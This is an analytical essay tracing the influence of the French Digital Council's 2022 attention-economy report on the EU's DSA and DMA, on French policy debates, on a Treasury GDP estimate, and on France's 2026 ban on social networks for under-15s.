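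In France, the philosopher Gaspard Kœnig had proposed banning social networks for under-16s, by analogy with alcohol. Tisseron replied that children were already using them from the age of nine despite a minimum age of 13, so the existing limit should be enforced before anyone added another. Kœnig also defended the ban on grounds of equality, because educated parents already restrict their children's screens while poorer children are left to themselves. The council never really answers this argument, although its own evidence shows that disadvantaged children have the most exposure. It objects to banning people from services but is willing to discuss banning designs.

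### What the DSA changed between draft and final text

Alombert and Kokshagina wrote while EU institutions were negotiating the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the European Commission had proposed in December 2020. They thought the draft would very probably fail to address the capture of attention. Their objections concerned the risks it named, the remedies it required and the authorities that would enforce it.

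The draft Digital Services Act required the largest platforms to assess "intentional manipulation" of their services. The council thought this wording referred to outsiders, such as people running fake accounts, rather than to the platforms' own choices. Article 34 of the final law addresses this by covering risks that arise from a service's design or functioning, including its algorithms, as well as from its use. Those risks include serious harm to physical and mental well-being, and the preamble mentions interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addictions. Platforms still carry out the assessment themselves, which had also concerned the council.

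The authors doubted that anyone would treat the core of a platform's business model as a risk. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as changes to interfaces, recommender systems and advertising. But a platform can choose among these measures, and nothing in the article prevents it from earning more when people stay longer. Article 28 forbids advertising to minors based on profiling, but the criticism still largely applies to how platforms treat adults.

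The draft also gave most of the supervision to the country where a platform had its main European establishment, and gave the Commission a secondary role. The council mentioned the Irish authority's record on data protection as a reason to worry. Under the final text, the Commission alone enforces the special duties of the largest platforms, including Articles 34, 35 and 38, and it can also enforce the general duties against them. This meets the objection for the companies the council had most in mind. National authorities still supervise smaller platforms.

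The Council had hoped for a further European policy that would cover on-demand video and dating sites of any size. The DSA's rules on systemic risk apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They do not cover Netflix, whatever its size, because it supplies its own catalogue and does not host material from users.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the EU also adopted in 2022, deals with interoperability. Together the two laws cover parts of five of the council's six legal proposals:

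| Council's proposal | Closest rule in the 2022 laws | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Right to know | DSA, Article 27: platforms explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions | Notifications, streaks and other techniques |
| European policy | DSA, Articles 34 and 35: the largest platforms assess and reduce systemic risks | Smaller services and most on-demand video |
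| Right to configure | DSA, Article 38: the largest platforms offer at least one option without profiling | A general right to choose topics and senders |
| Penalties for deceptive design | DSA, Article 25: platforms must not deceive or manipulate users through their interfaces | Practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers |
| Right to disconnect | None | The whole proposal |
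| Interoperability | DMA, Article 7: the largest messaging services open to competitors | Social networks |

Article 25 passed without the indicators that Pineau wanted. It forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise "materially" impair their free and informed decisions, so regulators and courts will have to decide case by case what counts as material. It does not cover Kokshagina's own example of a dark pattern, a cookie banner with no option to refuse, because data protection law governs that.

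Articles 27 and 38 give users less than the CNCDH had asked for. A platform can describe its algorithm in terms and conditions that few people read, and it does not have to make the option without profiling the default.

On interoperability, the European Parliament voted for a version of the DMA, which the council describes, that would have required dominant social networks to connect with competitors free of charge. The final Article 7 applies only to messaging. It covers messages and files between two people at first, groups after two years and calls after four. This corresponds to the middle option on the council's list. It leaves out the feed, where most of the competition for attention takes place, so it does little to help users escape an algorithm they dislike.

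These resemblances don't show that the council influenced EU law. The Commission had proposed both acts thirteen months before the report appeared. Forestier and colleagues cited the draft DSA's option of a feed without profiling in October 2021, and Alombert and Kokshagina themselves mention that negotiators were discussing a ban on deceptive design.

### The response in France

The report's effect on French politics is easier to trace, at least in written records. Bernard Perrut, a deputy for the conservative party Les Républicains, asked the government how to limit the harm done by the attention economy. His written question, *Limitation des effets néfastes de la course à la captation de l'attention*, was published on 25 January 2022. He did not name the council, but his closing questions repeat those in the council's summary almost word for word.

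The government replied to question 43773 on 3 May. It credited the council with analysing how platforms capture attention and identifying ways to soften the effects, but did not endorse any of the twelve proposals. Instead, it pointed to a February plan on children's screen use and a March law on parental controls. It also said that the DSA treated harm to people's mental capacities or health as a systemic risk. The final text, which negotiators had agreed on by then, supported that reading better than the draft the council had criticised. However, the final law refers to mental well-being, which a person can keep while losing the habit of concentrating.

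In March 2022 the Conseil national du numérique published eighteen policy orientations, six of them on attention. The council no longer phrased its proposals as questions. It wanted to "impose" interoperability, create a right to configure, penalise abusive designs and require better information about how platforms capture attention. It also called for research and for networks that strengthen joint attention. The list omitted the wider right to disconnect and the separate European policy, even though Kokshagina had named the European policy as a priority two months earlier.

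Another French body had similar ideas. In September 2021 President Emmanuel Macron asked the sociologist Gérald Bronner to lead a commission on information in the digital age. In his mission letter, which Vie publique reproduces, Macron wrote of freeing people from "algorithmic bubbles". According to Tech Policy Press' *The Bronner Report on Disinformation Hints at Macron's Political Priorities*, the fourteen-member commission submitted its report on 11 January 2022, with thirty recommendations that might affect France's position on the DSA.

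Bronner's diagnosis overlaps with the council's. At a hearing in November 2022 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Gérald Bronner*), he told deputies that platforms' algorithms promote anger because it keeps people on the platforms. But he was more interested in false beliefs than the council was, and had more confidence in teaching people to reason methodically, which he considered probably the least illiberal way to regulate the market for information. Alombert and Kokshagina also value education, but they doubt that individuals can protect themselves while platforms' designs and business models stay the same.

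A third French text, *Pour une amélioration de la proposition de règlement* (Bono-Vandorme and Le Grip, 2022), appeared on 19 January. It is a report for the National Assembly's European affairs committee on improving the draft DSA. Constance Le Grip was also a parliamentary member of the Conseil national du numérique, so she could have brought the council's ideas directly into the Assembly's discussion of the law, though her membership does not show that she did.

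## How the ideas were used in France and the EU from 2023 to 2026

For three years the council kept using its 2022 report, mainly to argue that people should be able to choose who ranks their feeds. Meanwhile, French politicians moved towards banning younger teenagers from social networks, a measure the council disliked.

### A booklet for the public

In 2023 the council and Designers Éthiques, Karl Pineau's association, wrote a short guide for the general public, *Économie de l'attention*. They copied the 2022 report's definition of the attention economy word for word, and reused its description of business models and its explanation of random rewards, likes and notifications. They also simplified the report, writing that even shops and booking sites collect data to prolong use, which blurs the distinction Pineau had drawn with his Amazon example.

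The new practical advice was for readers not to feel too guilty about screen time, because the responsibility lies with companies. It also included talking about habits with friends and family instead of counting minutes, adjusting notifications, protecting sleep and trying alternatives such as Mastodon.

Some of the booklet's legal information is too optimistic. It states that platforms must now offer a chronological feed, which could let users avoid the platform's advertising. The DSA requires an option without profiling, but that option need not be chronological and can still carry advertisements. The booklet also lists Telegram among the messaging services that must open to competitors, although none of the companies covered by the DMA owned Telegram.

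Its best addition is a concrete version of the right to configure. An independent application would work like an email program, gathering posts from several networks and letting the user decide which to see. People would no longer depend on each platform to design good settings.

*Économie de l’attention, économie de la désinformation*, a fact sheet on false information, quotes the same definition and reuses the business models the council described. It also describes an experiment in which researchers from Chicago and Columbia gave people a browser extension that hid toxic posts. Participants saw 23% less advertising on Facebook and 9% less on Twitter. A company that removes such posts may therefore lose money, which is the conflict of interest that Alombert and Kokshagina had described.

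### Choosing who ranks the feed

The council developed the idea of outside tools in its note *Cultiver la richesse des réseaux* (2024). The note followed evidence that Alombert and Joëlle Toledano, an economist on the council, gave to the États généraux de l'information, a national consultation on news and information.

They argue that a social network looks like a single product but is really a bundle of services, such as recommendation, moderation and search. The owner has a monopoly on each of them. If other organisations could supply these services, someone could stay on X with their friends and let a newspaper or an association rank the posts. The council lists several ways to get there:

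- **More feeds:** the platform itself offers a choice of recommender systems, as Bluesky does.
- **Browser extensions:** outside software changes what a page displays. The French association Tournesol already offers alternative recommendations on YouTube this way.
- **Middleware:** a separate service sits between the network and the user, and ranks or moderates posts.
- **Independent applications:** users read the network through another company's software. Twitter and Reddit had recently made this too expensive for many developers.
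- **Unbundling:** the law gives outside companies access to the resources they need to compete.

The diagnosis, the right to configure and interoperability all come from the 2022 report, though the council had already discussed unbundling in 2020. The note covers the economics in more detail than the report. A second recommender system costs money, and the council expected users to cover this through more advertising, a fee or volunteers' time. It wanted independent data on how platforms earn and share revenue before anyone set the terms of access.

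A company that funded an outside recommender system through advertising would have the same reason to prolong visits as the platform. People would also have to make the effort to choose one, as they would with any right to configure. The proposal looks most useful for people who already know what they dislike about their feed.

The council also blames disinformation "massively" on recommender systems, which goes too far. The fact sheet cites a study in which 61% of French participants visited no unreliable source. If a minority of users account for most of the false information people read, those users' habits probably matter too.

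### From feeds to chatbots

The 2022 report had already discussed Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion. After the release of ChatGPT, the council became more interested in chatbots as a way to get information. It pointed out in the 2024 note that Perplexity, an AI search service, already let people ask questions about material on YouTube and Reddit. A chatbot could summarise discussions from several networks and apply a user's own rules about what to show. But a company that owned both the network and the chatbot could keep outsiders away from both. The council's example was Grok, the chatbot xAI offered to paying subscribers of X.

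A month later, Alombert (2024) extended the argument in *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives*, citing the 2022 report in support. She feared that text generators would flood networks with false stories and with fake accounts whose clicks would push those stories up the rankings.

Her second argument extends Stiegler's worry about automatic search suggestions to whole texts generated by language models. These models predict likely sequences of words, so she expects them to favour what is already common. She argues that culture grows more uniform each time their output is used to train later models.

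Alombert writes that such models cannot produce anything original, but this does not follow from how they work, since the most probable answer to an unusual question may itself be unusual. She also weakens the claim by citing the surprising moves of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and by accepting that generated material can contribute to human creativity. Her narrower worry that millions of people who rely on the same few systems may start to write alike is more plausible.

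Neither argument is about time spent. A companion chatbot designed to keep people talking would fit the 2022 report's definition of the attention economy more closely than one that writes dull prose.

In the same note, Alombert criticised proposals to restrict users, such as former education minister Najat Vallaud-Belkacem's idea of rationing internet data. She thought the state should limit the platforms' power first. To support this, she wrote that the 2022 report had shown that platforms' features and business models cause the capture of attention and widespread disinformation, though the report's own claims about cause and effect were more cautious.

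### The TikTok inquiry

In 2025 the National Assembly held an inquiry into TikTok's psychological effects on minors. The Assembly's record of 2 June covers the hearing of Gilles Babinet, co-president of the French Digital Council, and Jean Cattan, its secretary-general. The council also prepared a written note with links to the 2022 report and both notes from 2024.

Cattan again asked for more user settings and for interoperability, for adults as well as minors. He also asked for a stronger duty to help people move between networks. Users now have to transfer their own data, which few manage. Cattan preferred the model of telephone companies, where the new provider has to make sure that the customer loses nothing. He thought the European Commission spent too much effort checking companies' risk assessments and should instead open the companies' networks to others.

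Laure Miller, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked about banning social networks for children under 15 or 16. Babinet replied that such a ban would excuse the platforms' practices by suggesting that the networks were safe for everyone else, which he compared to claiming that cigarettes are dangerous only before the age of 15. He was willing to consider a ban up to the age of 6.

Miller pointed out that France both forbids tobacco to young people and campaigns against smoking at every age. This is a good answer because it uses Babinet's own analogy against him. Babinet's remaining argument was a political prediction that a society which has passed a ban will feel it has dealt with the problem. The inquiry's chair, Arthur Delaporte, gave Babinet some support by noting that some of the young people whose suicides the inquiry had heard about were sixteen, so a limit of fifteen would not have covered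 them.

The inquiry published its report on 11 September 2025. It contained 43 proposals, including a ban for under-15s that would exempt messaging services, a digital curfew from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. and an offence of "digital negligence" for parents (Blocman, 2025, *Report of the parliamentary committee of enquiry into the psychological effects*). The ban went against the council's advice, but the inquiry also wanted EU law to require "algorithmic pluralism", which is close to the council's alternative of a choice of recommender systems.

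### The Treasury puts a price on lost attention

The French Treasury, part of the economy ministry, made the most substantial use of the report outside the council's circle. Its paper *L'économie de l'attention à l'ère du numérique* (Chardon-Boucaud, 2025) adapted the report's table of business models. The new version leaves out shops and booking sites, adds the professional networks LinkedIn and Indeed, and puts YouTube in one row instead of two. The paper also cites the report as a literature review on the possible harms of the attention economy.

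The attempt to express those harms as a share of GDP was new. The largest part of the estimate concerns children's ability to think and learn:

1. In PISA, the OECD's international tests of fifteen-year-olds, pupils who used a smartphone at school for more than three hours a day scored 30 to 50 points lower in mathematics than those who used one for less than two. This comparison allows for social background.
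2. Chardon-Boucaud assumes the same gap in reading and science, which makes the total score 6% to 10% lower.
3. OECD research suggests that a 3% fall in scores would eventually reduce French GDP by up to 2.3%. If every child were a heavy user, the loss would therefore be 4.5 to 7.5 points of GDP.
4. Assuming that 30% of children are heavy users, the loss comes to between 1.4 and 2.3 points by about 2060.

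Chardon-Boucaud adds 0.4 points for working time lost to distraction and 0.2 for poorer mental health, giving a total of 2 to 3 points.

The arithmetic is correct, but the first step treats a correlation as an effect. Pupils who struggle with mathematics may take out their phones because they are bored or lost. The 30% comes from a survey that counted teenagers who spend more than 35 hours a week in front of any screen, including television. These are not necessarily the teenagers who use phones for three hours at school. Persuasive design also doesn't explain all phone use. Chardon-Boucaud calls the 30% a strong assumption, partly offset by assuming no harm to the other 70%, and asks readers to treat the total with caution. Even as an order of magnitude, the total depends on a causal link that the 2022 report treated as unsettled.

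The paper discusses a policy of letting users choose who supplies their recommendations. It attributes this idea to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, the law scholar Maria Luisa Stasi and the signatories of a 2024 newspaper article, including the heads of the French data protection and telecoms regulators. The council was therefore one of several proponents of the idea.

### A new council for AI

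Ten days after Babinet and Cattan's hearing, the government announced it would replace the council. According to ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum*, the minister Clara Chappaz presented the successor on 12 June 2025, with Anne Bouverot and Guillaume Poupard as co-chairs. A decree of 4 September turned the council into the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, the French AI and Digital Council.

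In its statement of intent for 2025–27, the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique (AI and Digital Council) presents itself as the same institution as the Digital Council, with a wider remit. It is still an unpaid advisory body whose members serve two-year terms. Its web page *The AI and Digital Council* lists two co-chairs and fifteen members, four of them from Parliament. The economy ministry's directorate for enterprises, which also worked on the Treasury paper, hosts its staff.

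The new council keeps an archive of the old one's publications, but neither Alombert nor Kokshagina is listed as a member. The institution therefore lost the main advocates of the argument about attention just as Parliament was turning to age limits.

### France votes for a ban

On 21 July 2026 the French Parliament voted to ban children under 15 from social networks. The Senate approved the law by 243 votes to 2 and the National Assembly by 279 to 81 (Loupia, *Réseaux sociaux interdits aux moins de 15 ans*, 2026). France was the first EU country to adopt such a ban, according to Euronews (*La France devient le premier pays de l’UE à interdire les réseaux*, 2026).

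The law exempts online encyclopaedias, educational and scientific directories, and open-source software platforms. Parliament intended it to apply to new accounts from 1 September 2026 and to existing ones from 1 January 2027. But the day after the vote, Boero (2026) wrote in *La loi qui interdit les réseaux sociaux aux moins de 15 ans* that the September date was in doubt.

Xinhua's *France : l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux aux moins de 15 ans* (2026) describes the main objections. Delaporte, who had chaired the TikTok inquiry, said that nobody had settled how platforms would check ages. Julie Groffe-Charrier, a lawyer at Université Paris-Saclay, considered the law largely a statement of principle. She argued that France could set the aim, but that EU law made it hard to dictate to platforms how to achieve it. Chardon-Boucaud had been more hopeful in the Treasury paper, reading the Commission's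 guidelines of July 2025 as allowing each country to set a minimum age and make platforms check it.

Cattan had warned the inquiry about a related problem. He read the EU Court of Justice's 2023 *Google Ireland* judgment to mean that a member state could act only against specific platforms on specific questions. Parliament's final compromise replaced a blacklist of platforms with a broad ban, according to L'Internaute's *Réseaux sociaux : comment les sites vont-ils appliquer l'interdiction d'accès* (2026). If Cattan was right, this change made the law harder to defend.

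On 14 September, two weeks after the planned start date for new accounts, the government announced that it would submit a new version of the law to Brussels. Jonniaux (2026), in *Réseaux sociaux interdits aux moins de 15 ans*, called this a radical change of course that would require the rest of Europe to do its part.

### Banning access or changing design

A ban gives everyone a simple rule, and nobody has to prove which feature harms which child. It may also help parents who cannot act alone. A child loses touch with friends by being the only one in the class without Snapchat, but loses much less if the whole class is off it. Together with Gaspard Kœnig's point about equality between rich and poor families, this is a better argument than the one digital minister Anne Le Hénanff gave after the vote. She said pupils were more attentive without mobile phones, which is a reason to keep phones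 out of lessons.

The left-wing deputy Louis Boyard called the law unworkable and claimed that two-thirds of young Australians had got round their country's ban. Even if his figure is correct, keeping the other third off social networks would have a large effect. But young people may get round a ban by posing as adults, and would then lose any protection designed for minors.

Changing the design would protect adults and sixteen-year-olds too, without asking everyone to prove their age. Children could also keep the friendships and information they find online. However, regulators would have to identify harmful designs and make very large companies abandon them. Grégoire Borst, a professor of developmental psychology, expected little from a ban on its own and wanted audits of algorithms as well. The two approaches are compatible, and the council's case against a ban is weakest where the council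 presents them as alternatives.

### Slow progress in Brussels

The design approach depends mostly on the EU. On 12 December 2023 the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for new rules against digital addiction. The council observed in its 2024 note that the resolution also mentioned opening networks to outside tools and letting users configure them. The resolution put political pressure on the Commission but imposed no duties on platforms.

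The Commission already had powers under the DSA. It used them to open proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and Meta in May 2024, partly to determine whether they had failed to manage the risk of addiction and to protect minors. Both cases were still open when Chardon-Boucaud described them in September 2025.

Under the more specific guidelines of July 2025, platforms should not use certain especially addictive techniques, such as infinite scroll, on minors. This is close to what the council wanted in 2022, but it covers only children. Chardon-Boucaud thought the EU might later extend the protection to all users.

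The Commission was also preparing a Digital Fairness Act in September 2025. Chardon-Boucaud suggested that it might restrict addictive features more widely, for example by banning "loot boxes", which mobile game players often pay for without knowing what is inside. Such a law could apply to games and other services that fall outside the DSA's rules on systemic risk.

Some politicians who passed the 2022 laws have lost patience. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament who worked on the DMA, said at a conference organised by the child-protection association e-Enfance (2026) that she had become much more critical of the Commission's ability to act. She accepted that there were technical reasons for the delay, since France's regulator had received its role only in 2024 and teams take time to build.

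### How much of this came from the report?

Miller asked the council in 2025 whether it had helped to shape the DSA. Cattan replied that the 2022 report had "significantly" influenced debates and led to closer exchanges with the government. He described informal contact between the council and ministers' offices, and monthly meetings with officials. His claim is plausible, but it is the council's own account, and informal conversations leave few records. Negotiators also settled the DSA within a few months of the report's publication, and Cattan said the economy ministry led France's work on it.

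The written evidence supports different conclusions for different measures:

| Later work or decision | Connection with the 2022 report |
|---|---|
| 2023 booklet | Direct use of the definition and business models |
| *Cultiver la richesse des réseaux* | Shared author and ideas, but no citation of the report |
| Alombert's note of March 2024 | Direct citation |
| Council's note to the TikTok inquiry | Direct link to the report |
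| TikTok inquiry's proposals | Evidence from the council, and a similar idea about algorithms |
| Treasury paper | Direct citation and an adapted table |
| French ban for under-15s | Contrary to the report's preference |
| EU action on addictive design | Similar aims, which do not by themselves show influence |

These direct citations come from the council or Alombert herself, except for the Treasury paper and the fact sheet. None comes from an EU institution.

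Some of the resemblance arose because the same people were involved. The TikTok inquiry heard Toledano and the law professor Célia Zolynski a week before Babinet and Cattan appeared (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 16*, 2025). In its 2024 note, the council names Zolynski among those who want to give users more control over social networks. She had already written about the capture of attention in 2019, so the inquiry could have learned of such ideas without the council's report. In another hearing, the computer scientist Serge Abiteboul traced some of the DSA's approach to another French report, from 2019 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu*).
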